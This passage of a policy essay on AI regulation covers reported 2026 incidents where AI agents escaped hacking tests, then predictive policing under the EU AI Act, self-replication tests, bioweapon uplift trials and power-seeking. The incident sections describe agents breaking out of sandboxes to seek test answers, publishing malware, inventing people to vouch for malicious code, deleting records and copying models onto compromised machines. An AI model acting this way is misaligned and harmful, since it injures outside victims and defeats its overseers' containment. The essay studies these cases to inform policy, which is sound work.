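Other governments also concentrate on uses. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Rules there prohibit uses of AI nearly four times as often as AI capabilities, "so enforcement waits on harm", they write. This slightly overstates the problem. Enforcement does have to wait until someone breaks the rule, but a regulator can punish a company for scraping faces without finding anyone who was harmed.

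### Agents that attacked outsiders

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, each disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders during tests of the agents' hacking ability. In all three cases the models were running without the filters that normally block such attacks.

OpenAI's case was the largest. Its agents were taking a test in which they had to exploit software flaws, and they were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got online through flaws in an internal software service, which they also used to leave each other messages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages, 93% were among the 198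 (out of 898) that OpenAI's models had never solved. The break-in did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's grader checked for, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the grader was stricter.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI (2026) added that its agents had also accessed four accounts on four other services.

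OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour it was available. The model then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. In another, a model broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows. Anthropic later reported that this model had also deleted records.

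AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

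### How much the incidents prove

Anthropic first treated its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, because the models had written in their reasoning that the real internet was a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) viewed the incidents more seriously. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These simulated results may not predict what the models would do elsewhere.

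The incidents also show that records of harm can be unreliable. The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which stayed hidden until August. Waiting for documented harm before acting on AI agents means relying partly on developers to look for their own accidents.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, and none copied itself out of the test. The damage was no worse than that of many ordinary hacks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as OpenAI's agents did, and a rogue AI that has left its servers and is evading human control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* nevertheless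 counts the Hugging Face break-in as documented evidence of patterns that could lead to a loss of control.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", a description its critics think flatters the company. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says basic engineering would have prevented the incident and that talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that "someone left the door open" and that Congress should regulate how companies contain their models. Willison (2026) found AISI's results entirely unsurprising because AISI had combined internet access with disabled filters.

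The critics are clearly right about AISI and largely right about Anthropic. Their argument fits OpenAI less well, because its agents had to find and exploit unknown flaws to get out. Klonick also wrote before OpenAI and Anthropic gave fuller accounts, which put more of the blame on the models. But she has a good point about remedies, since Anthropic itself believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented its incidents. The incidents therefore support strict rules for testing more directly than a ban on models that can hack. They do help the case for the Beijing scientists' limit on autonomous cyberattacks in one respect, by showing that the ability is real.

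### A certain harm and an uncertain one

The disagreement about evidence is partly about arithmetic. Suppose a welfare agency's software wrongly cuts off 1,000 people every year, and an AI model could help somebody start an epidemic that harms ten million people. If experts put the yearly chance of that epidemic anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, multiplying the number of people by the chance gives an expected harm of between 100 and 100,000 people a year.

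| Yearly chance of the epidemic | Expected number harmed per year | Compared with the welfare software | Chance of at least one epidemic in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | One tenth | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | Equal | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 100 times | 26% |

The software is the more urgent problem if the experts' lowest estimate is right, but the model is a hundred times worse if their highest is right. Someone who cares equally about every victim could therefore reasonably prioritize either one.

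Waiting for evidence of harm would not establish how likely an epidemic is. Even if the true chance were 1 in 100 a year, there would be a 90% chance of no epidemic in the next ten years. The government would need about 300 years without an epidemic to rule out that figure with 95% confidence. For a danger like this, requiring documented harm before a ban means not acting until the disaster has happened.

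Nuclear engineers had a similar problem, because they could not wait for reactors to melt down before estimating the risk. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe how a 1975 study of reactor safety broke a rare accident into smaller failures and estimated the chance of each. They warn that the method works best when engineers can list the possible failures in advance, and that engineers can't do this for general-purpose AI.

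Even so, a rough calculation shows how near misses can count as evidence. A different disaster, also harming ten million people, might require an agent to break out of a test, copy itself to computers its developer can't reach, avoid detection and then cause mass harm. If each step has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous steps have happened, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. If incidents like July's showed that the first step was almost certain, the chance would rise to about 1 in 1,000 and the expected harm from 1,000 people to about 10,000, even though no such disaster had occurred. The other three probabilities would still be guesses, and campaigners and sceptics disagree mostly about numbers of that kind.

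Governments collect this sort of evidence poorly. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions they studied required near misses to be reported or had a way to escalate a report on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible.

### What irreversibility adds

Two dangers with the same expected harm can require different treatment if a government can undo the harm from only one of them. If it leaves the welfare software running for two years while it gathers evidence, another 2,000 people lose their benefits, but the agency can pay them back. If it permits the AI model for two years and the true chance of an epidemic is 1 in 100 a year, it accepts a risk of about 2% of an epidemic that nobody can undo. A temporary ban on the model might therefore be justified even if the expected harm later proves small, provided that researchers use the time to narrow the range of risk estimates.

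This reasoning assumes that a government can easily lift a ban. Klonick doubts this because any regulation is hard to replace once people have built around it. Her example is cookie notices on websites, which persist even though they achieve little. Irreversibility is a reason to act early, but also to be careful about rules made in a hurry.

Some supporters of bans would rather avoid the calculation. Jackson and colleagues point out that the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines treat certain risks as intolerable rather than as risks to manage. The EU reasons similarly about social scoring. But the weapons treaties are imperfect precedents for banning something before it has harmed anyone, since gas and landmines had killed many people before governments outlawed them.

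### How precaution can be abused

If bans depend only on expected harm, whoever imagines the largest disaster can make the strongest case. An event that would harm all eight billion people on Earth, with a yearly chance of one in a million, has an expected harm of 8,000 people a year, eight times that of the welfare software. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected harm is eight people a year. Nobody can tell those two chances apart for an event that has never happened. A sensible defence is to require evidence for at least some of the steps that lead to the disaster, not just a frightening account of how it might end.

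Police can use the same argument against a use ban. They can argue that a terrorist attack is rare but terrible, that live cameras might prevent one, and that police should therefore scan everybody. Rights advocates who accept untested fears as grounds for limiting AI laboratories will find it harder to reject them as grounds for surveillance.

Companies can also gain from alarm. Klonick argues that OpenAI's apology also advertised the power of its models shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public, though she does not think it staged the break-in. She also thinks the alarm leads legislators to the wrong remedy. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed a law requiring large developers to be able to shut their systems down. In her view, this would not address OpenAI's decision to disable its own safeguards or the lack of outside oversight.

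A government that acts on feared harm also needs less proof, so its decisions are harder to contest. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, whom Klonick cites, considers such controls an unofficial kill switch with serious due-process problems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for restraint more generally in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, on the grounds that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. Their view is persuasive if failures stay small enough to learn from, as they did in July.

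One protection against excessive precaution is to review each ban and drop it if the fear behind it proves unfounded. The European Commission reviews the AI Act's list of bans, Article 5, every year, but the review's two conditions concern new bans, and it includes no test for lifting an existing one. The Act does include such a test for its high-risk list, from which the Commission may remove a use that no longer poses a high risk.

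## Defining a banned use: the case of predictive policing

Legislators have to define what they ban, and the everyday name for a use can cover more than one activity, even if having a name makes a use seem easier to define than a capability. Police forces have used "predictive policing" to mean both forecasting where crime will happen and scoring people on how likely they are to be involved in it, and the EU has banned only some of the scoring.

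### From old records to a prediction

A place-based system divides a city into small squares and ranks them by how much crime it expects in each. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, used squares 150 metres wide and three kinds of crime: burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Their model gives each square an expected rate of crime:

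rate = μ + the sum of θωe^(−ωt) over earlier crimes in that square

Here μ is the square's long-run rate, estimated from the past 365 days, and t is the number of days since each earlier crime. Every crime raises the rate for a while, because one burglary often leads to another nearby. θ is the average number of follow-on crimes, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. If μ is 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, a burglary yesterday adds about 0.018 to the square's rate, nearly doubling it, while a burglary a month ago adds only 0.001. Officers get a map of the top 20 squares before each shift and patrol them when they have time.

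A person-based system ranks people instead. The first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List counted a person's links to murder victims. Two people were linked if police had arrested them together, or had arrested each of them with the same third person. Later versions used a person's age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence and weapons, and how often they had been shot or assaulted. By July 2018 the police had scores for 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Anyone arrested in the four years before the calculation got a score, even if the arrest was for a minor traffic offence, but gunshot victims with no arrest record did not.

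### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Police records reflect where officers looked for crime as well as where it happened. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal amounts of crime, but by chance last year's records show 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. Predictive policing software sends each day's patrol to the neighbourhood with the higher total, and the officers find a crime there every other day. After 100 days the totals are 110 and 40. The software now predicts almost three times as much crime in the first neighbourhood, and the error persists because no patrol goes to the second.

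*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why this feedback loop happens. Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they come from both neighbourhoods in the model, but they don't remove it. The paper also shows that police can stop the loop by adjusting the data they feed into the software, without rebuilding the software itself. The loop therefore supports a rule about data as much as it supports a ban.

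The feedback loop should be worst for offences that officers mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, and milder for burglary. In Los Angeles, 97% of the squares that Mohler and colleagues' model flagged on one day were flagged again the next day, and 62% were still flagged a month later. A feedback loop would produce that pattern, but so would burglars who keep returning to the same streets.

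### How well the forecasts work

The best-known failure of predictive policing is in Plainfield, New Jersey. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 forecasts that the company PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, made for the city's police in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the right type. The success rate for burglary forecasts was 0.1%.

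Reporters could run this test only because Plainfield's police hardly used the product. When officers visit a predicted square and no crime occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the visit may have deterred the crime. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that, of the departments it asked, only Plainfield supplied patrol records covering a long enough period to distinguish these possibilities.

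Almost any software of this kind would have a low hit rate. PredPol issued about 80 forecasts a day for Plainfield, where police never recorded more than 22 crimes of all types in a day. The model that Mohler and colleagues tested did little better by this measure. In one Los Angeles division, it marked 40 squares a day and predicted just under 5% of the roughly nine crimes a day, or about one hit for every 100 squares. Yet across the test areas, the model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the police's own analysts did.

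So Plainfield's figure is poor evidence that the software was worse than the alternatives, but it shows how often officers would arrive and find no crime. David Weisburd, a criminologist who reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders, told The Markup that such errors are destructive because bad things can happen wherever police are sent. An earlier Markup investigation of 38 cities found that the forecasts fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

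The Los Angeles trial is also the most favourable evidence that forecasts reduce crime. On each of 510 days, officers in three divisions were randomly assigned map squares chosen by either the software or an analyst, and were not told which. Crime was lower on days when officers spent more time patrolling the software's squares, and Mohler and colleagues estimated a 7.4% reduction at average patrol levels.

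The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* points out that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol. The statistical problems are more serious. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, describes the 7.4% as an improvement over patrols guided by analysts, but the comparison was with no patrols in the squares. The software's estimated effect was about twice the analysts', but the difference is smaller than its margin of error and could easily be due to chance. The researchers also didn't randomize the amount of patrol time. Officers have less free time on busy days, so more patrolling would coincide with less crime even if the patrols had no effect.

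A separate randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime, although the trial was small and some districts did not follow the programme properly. On this evidence, place-based software predicts crime modestly better than an analyst with a map, but nobody has shown convincingly that it prevents more crime.

### What happened to the people on Chicago's list

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared 426 people Chicago's police put on the list in 2013 with similar people they left off. Being on the list made no measurable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. Only three of the city's 405 murder victims over the following year were on it.

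The list did affect arrests. People on it were nearly three times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, though this estimate is based on only nine arrests among people on the list and five in the comparison group. According to the police department, this was because officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The model had predicted who would be murdered, so officers were treating likely victims as likely offenders.

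Later versions may have been more accurate. The developers reported that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. But the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that nobody had evaluated versions two to five, and that the scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019. The scores also counted arrests that never led to a conviction. One district commander believed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but 16% were confirmed members. The department shut the programme down in November 2019.

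### Britain

Predictive policing is still common in Britain. *Automated Racism*, a February 2025 report by Amnesty International UK, found that at least 33 police forces, almost three quarters of the country's total, were trying to predict crime with such systems. They include London's Metropolitan Police and West Midlands Police. Amnesty argues that the systems rely on discriminatory data and breach human rights law.

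An older British test suggests that some predictive policing tools can predict recorded crime. In early 2013, Mohler and colleagues ran their model in Kent without showing its predictions to officers. In the Maidstone area, the squares the model flagged covered 0.11% of the land and contained 9.8% of the crimes. This result doesn't answer Amnesty's objection, because software can predict recorded crime well and still reproduce the bias in how police record it.

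### Three tools under Article 5

The EU's ban applies only when three conditions are all met. Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence. And the assessment must be "based solely on" profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics, such as nationality, debts or type of car. The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

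The European Commission's guidelines deal almost directly with two cases, a street-level heat map of burglary risk and a score calculated from a person's age and address. Their reasoning also covers a third case, in which an officer sees the same score and adds a note.

| Tool | Under the ban | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map of burglary risk by street | Legal | It assesses places, not people |
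| Heat map whose results raise the scores of people living on high-risk streets | Banned if the score uses only personal characteristics | The street's risk has become part of a person's profile |
| Score from age and address | Banned | It uses only personal characteristics |
| The same score, with an officer's note saying "I agree" | Banned | A human has looked at it but has added no facts |
| The same score, consulted by an officer who already had a witness to the suspect selling stolen goods | Legal, but high-risk | The officer's assessment already rested on a verifiable fact |

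The note matters only for what it contains and when the officer learned it. Many notes, such as "he walked away when he saw my car", fall between the last two rows and are harder to classify. The Commission says that anything added to a profile must be "real, substantial and meaningful", which rules out a token addition but leaves much open to dispute. A high score may also prompt an officer to look for facts, and if the officer looks long enough, the file will resemble the lawful case.

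### The trouble with "solely"

The obvious alternatives to "solely" also have problems. If legislators had banned assessments based "partly" on personal characteristics, a parole board could not use a tool that considers a prisoner's age, although people commit far fewer crimes as they get older. If they had chosen "mainly", someone would have to measure how much each input contributes to a score. "Solely" avoids both problems, but developers could try to avoid the ban by adding one more input. The Commission requires that addition to be substantial, which brings the ban somewhat closer to "mainly" without requiring anyone to calculate each input's share of the score.

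The word also makes legality depend on who is being scored, so nobody can tell from the software alone whether using it is legal. In one of the Commission's examples, a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial may use a tool trained on criminal histories, age group, income and employment status. In another, police score children partly by their links to high-scoring siblings and friends, and that system is probably banned. The distinction is reasonable, since the defendant already faces an accusation based on evidence.

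Chicago's original list is harder to classify. It scored people by their associates, much as in the example about children, but it predicted who would be murdered. Article 5 covers only predictions that someone will commit a crime, so a vendor could sell a similar product in Europe as a way to protect potential victims. If officers then used it to find suspects, they would probably break the ban, but the vendor could say it had marketed nothing illegal.

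The ban probably doesn't cover some faulty tools. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to predict whether offenders would reoffend. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, and the justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. These people had already committed offences, so their assessments could usually draw on verifiable facts. The Commission's guidelines cite OxRec in a footnote to a sentence about the opportunities crime prediction offers.

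The ban also doesn't cover predictions about companies or administrative offences such as minor traffic violations. It generally doesn't apply to a shop or bank that profiles customers to protect its own business, unless the law requires the business to look for crime or the police ask it to. National security is exempt from the whole Act. AlgorithmWatch accurately describes predictive policing as only "partially banned".

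### Would a wider ban catch ordinary statistics?

Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's first customers, became the first American city to ban predictive policing in June 2020. Its ban covers forecasts about places as well as people, so a map predicting where burglaries will happen next week could be legal in the EU but illegal in Santa Cruz. In Britain, the Green MP Siân Berry proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill in June 2025 that would have stopped police from using AI or automated profiling to predict who will offend. Amnesty International UK's *Ban predictive policing* calls on governments across the UK to prohibit these tools and, until they do, to make police disclose how they use them.

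Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing* defines predictive policing systems as AI and algorithms that predict, profile or assess the likelihood of criminal behaviour in individuals or places. If a law used this definition, it could cover a sergeant who sorts last week's burglaries by street in a spreadsheet and sends a patrol to the street with the most. The definition could apply because sorting is an algorithm and the sergeant is using last week's burglaries to predict where next week's will happen.

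Exempting software that only displays past crimes could undermine a ban on forecasts, because records and forecasts are hard to separate. Mohler and colleagues found that the analysts' predictions were statistically no better than a map of the previous seven days' crimes. They estimated their own model's long-run rate from a year of past crimes. If police may patrol wherever last week's map shows the most crime, they can still do, less accurately, much of what the ban was meant to prevent.

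Companies can also redesign a product to fit such an exemption. By 2022 Geolitica was offering cheaper packages in which police chose the patrol areas themselves, using maps of where officers had already been. San Ramon, California, bought the cheapest package, which made no automated predictions.

A broad ban could also prevent useful work that forecasts where crime will happen but doesn't depend on sending police. In Newark, New Jersey, a method called risk terrain modelling compared crime reports with land use and showed that many serious assaults happened on vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

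For place-based tools, it might therefore be better to ban certain police responses to a forecast than the forecast itself. A city could forbid officers to stop or search anyone because of a forecast, but let planners use the same forecast to choose where to put street lights. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who wrote a book on police use of data, made a similar point to The Markup: "The problem with predictive policing is the policing part." Such a rule would not restrict ordinary crime statistics. It would not satisfy Amnesty, because extra patrols could still go to the same neighbourhoods, and an officer who wants to stop someone can usually give another reason.

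### Leaving the edges to the courts

Lawyers can reasonably reply that every area of law has borderline cases like these. Nobody can list in advance everything that counts as careless driving, yet courts routinely convict careless drivers. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, says that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment, and the EU's Court of Justice will ultimately decide what the article means. The ambiguity may even help if it makes police forces stay well away from borderline uses.

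The court has already interpreted a similar phrase in EU rules on air passenger data, which forbid harmful decisions about a person based "solely" on automated processing. In 2022 it held that a human must review each match individually, using objective criteria, to catch false positives and prevent discrimination. A judge who applied this reasoning to Article 5 would easily conclude that an officer who only wrote "I agree" had not done enough to avoid the ban.

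Courts can clarify what a ban covers in borderline cases only if those cases reach them. A person with a high risk score may notice only that police stop them more often. The Markup asked 37 American police departments whether a PredPol forecast had ever led directly to an arrest, and none could name one. National associations of defence lawyers and prosecutors could not recall a trial that began that way. In early 2026, a year after the EU's bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any action under them.

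An early case at the Court of Justice could settle whether any past arrest counts as a verifiable fact directly linked to criminal activity. In Chicago, everyone with a score had at least one arrest, but many had never been convicted. If the Court decided that an arrest was enough, a European force could lawfully build much the same list. If it required a conviction or a current suspicion, the force could score far fewer people.

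## Defining dangerous capabilities: self-replication, weapons uplift and power-seeking

A judge applying a capability red line would have to decide what an AI system can do, perhaps before it has done anything, whereas a judge deciding whether a police force broke a use ban can look at what its officers did. Whether a system has a capability depends on how well it has to perform, how often, and with how much help. Self-replication is the easiest of the disputed capabilities to define, because testers can break it into steps and check each one.

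### The steps of self-replication

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical risk report, defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the agent's weights, its application code and the software it needs to run. To do this, the agent has to obtain computing power, copy its weights there, start the copy and keep it running. For the copies to spread, each one must do the same.

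Early studies mostly tested these steps one at a time. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the models it tested could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security. They struggled to pass companies' identity checks for new customers and to set up copies that would last. The institute reasoned that a model that fails these tasks probably can't replicate, but that passing them all doesn't guarantee that it can. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested copying from start to finish, and one model succeeded 70% of the time, but they gave it direct access to the computer it had to copy itself to.

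In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) added the missing step of breaking into another computer. They told an AI agent to take over a second computer and set up a working model there, and counted a run as a success if the new copy answered questions. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs it didn't refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%.

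Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, reached 33%. In a separate demonstration, the researchers started it on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland and from there to India in under three hours, without further human help.

| Step | What the models did | What the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain computing power | Opus 4.6 took over the target in 35 of 36 runs | Finding targets on the internet and getting past normal defences |
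| Copy the weights | Opus 4.6 copied another model's weights in 35 of 36 runs; Qwen3.6-27B copied its own in 27 of 48 | Stealing a closed model's weights from its developer |
| Start the copy | Opus 4.6 got a working copy in 29 of 36 runs, Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 48 | Running the largest models, which need many specialised chips |
| Spread again | Qwen3.6-27B made a chain of three copies | Spreading without a list of targets |
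| Keep running | The last copy was still working when the researchers stopped | Surviving for weeks while people try to remove it |

The targets were deliberately easy. Each had a single flaw and no defences, and the agent had its address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding servers that an agent can reach and break into and that have powerful enough graphics chips.

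That obstacle may not last, according to *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). The two Anthropic researchers studied whether models could spread through cheap household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process. GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, the Chinese company that backs the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It reached all eight target machines in four of five runs and seven in the other, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

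Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) points out that these tests were also easier than real life because the researchers had removed some of the security steps. Still, Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate. They warn that a self-replicating model would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

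Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they rate the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed gave conflicting results. But their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, when Opus 4 was new. The later tests have made that rating out of date, at least for the ability to copy a model onto a poorly defended machine.

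### What counts as "itself"

In the tests with the highest success rates, the models copied other models rather than themselves. Opus 4.6 copied the weights of a Qwen model, because Anthropic doesn't give Claude access to its own weights. GLM-5.2 spread a model with eight billion parameters, far smaller than itself.

A strict definition would treat neither as self-replication. The Beijing scientists' red line, as IDAIS published it, is somewhat wider because it includes new systems "of similar or greater abilities". An agent that installed a weaker model on a thousand strangers' computers would not cross this line, even though it would cause the owners much the same problem as installing an equally capable one.

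Widening the definition to cover any AI model would include routine work, because engineers install models on new machines every day and many now ask AI agents to do it. Some of the agents that Air and colleagues tested downloaded a public model from Hugging Face instead of copying the files they had, as an engineer would probably have done. The danger comes from using a machine without its owner's permission. A better rule might therefore cover any system that can take over computers without permission and set up a model there that carries on the work. That would include Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, which can do this at least on easy targets, and exclude ordinary installation.

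Copies can also be too slow to matter. Zhou and Freeman split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. One such copy is hardly a threat, but a definition that ignores speed would count it. Requiring useful speed might exclude a hundred thousand such copies, which together might be a threat.

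### How often a model has to succeed

The success rates above leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the remaining 36, so its success rate is 33% without the refusals and 15% with them. The higher figure is the relevant one for a capability red line, because refusing doesn't remove an ability. A behaviour red line should be judged by the lower figure, though even that overstates the model's tendency to act this way unprompted, since the researchers had asked it to do the copying.

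Low success rates can also be misleading. A model that succeeds 6% of the time would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 tries, if its attempts were independent. The right threshold therefore depends on how many attempts a system could make before somebody noticed.

*SOCK* (2025), another set of replication tests, grades models by level instead of only as able or unable to replicate. Legislators could attach a duty to each level, such as stricter security at one and a prohibition at a higher one. They would still have to choose the level where the prohibition starts, but a developer would get a warning before reaching it.

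### What trials of weapons uplift have found

Uplift is how much an AI model's help raises a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. Researchers measure it by comparing a group given a model with a group that has only the internet. The result therefore depends on the people and the task as well as the model.

In a British trial, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recreating a virus. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that people with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as making success "almost five times more likely", which makes the common mistake of treating odds as probability. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance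 of failure, so how much the chance of success rises when the odds are multiplied by 4.7 depends on what that chance was without the model.

| Success without a model (assumed) | Success with 4.7 times the odds | How many times more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

Even in the row with the smallest effect, the model helps a great deal. But writing feasible instructions is easier than carrying them out, and a trial of practical work had a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices on laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the central tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically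 significant. Pooling the tasks suggested that having a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (success becomes less likely) to 2.6 (success becomes much more likely).

Both trials' results can be true, because someone may have excellent instructions and still contaminate every sample. The laboratory trial is better evidence about what a novice could achieve, but it used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at identifying a beginner's mistakes. AISI found that models were already up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments. According to Transformer, AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

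### When uplift is "meaningful"

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that researchers give 100 novices a model and another 100 only the internet. Ten people succeed with the model and five succeed without it. The difference is five percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 100 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 100) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points.

The 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −2 to 12 points, so the trial is compatible with a model that gives no help and with one that more than triples the success rate. The researchers would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of five points. Each group would then be nearly three times the size of the whole laboratory trial.

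Whether a model is legal can depend on who bears the burden of proof, which the term "meaningful uplift" doesn't settle. Suppose a law forbids models that raise a novice's chance of success by ten points or more. The best estimate is five points, but the true figure could be as low as zero or as high as 12. The model is legal if the regulator has to prove a breach, but illegal if the developer has to rule one out, as the Beijing scientists wanted.

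A bigger trial would measure uplift more precisely, but it wouldn't settle how much is too much. That depends on how many people would attempt the task and how much harm one success could do. A five-point rise in the success rate means one extra success if 20 people ever try, and 100 if 2,000 do. Biologists can estimate the harm, but estimating the number of attempts is a job for intelligence agencies, which may not know either.

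The measured uplift also depends on which tools the comparison group can use. If each new model raises the success rate by two percentage points, and testers always give the comparison group the previous model, each test will show a gain of only two points even though the rate rises by 20 points over ten releases. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this problem by measuring help to novices against the tools available in 2021. A fixed date makes the comparison harder to run, because testers can't recreate the internet of 2021 for volunteers, but it prevents small increases in danger from adding up unnoticed.

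### Whether a model can seek power and whether it will

Unlike self-replication and weapons uplift, which are capabilities, power-seeking is mostly a tendency. Uuk and colleagues use the term for an agent's tendency to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference because these help with almost any goal. An agent told to finish a long calculation by Friday has a reason to take over extra servers and to avoid being switched off before it finishes, even if nobody gave it any other goal.

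Testing the ability is fairly simple. A researcher tells the agent to acquire something, such as control of a server, and counts how often it succeeds. To test the inclination, the researcher gives the agent an unrelated job, leaves the server accessible and checks whether the agent takes control of it.

A model's ability to replicate itself can differ from its tendency to try. Success rates on AISI's replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but AISI saw no sign of models trying to replicate spontaneously. A less able model might try constantly and fail each time. A regulator who tested only ability would restrict the more able model and clear the one that kept trying, which could become dangerous as soon as its developer made it more competent.

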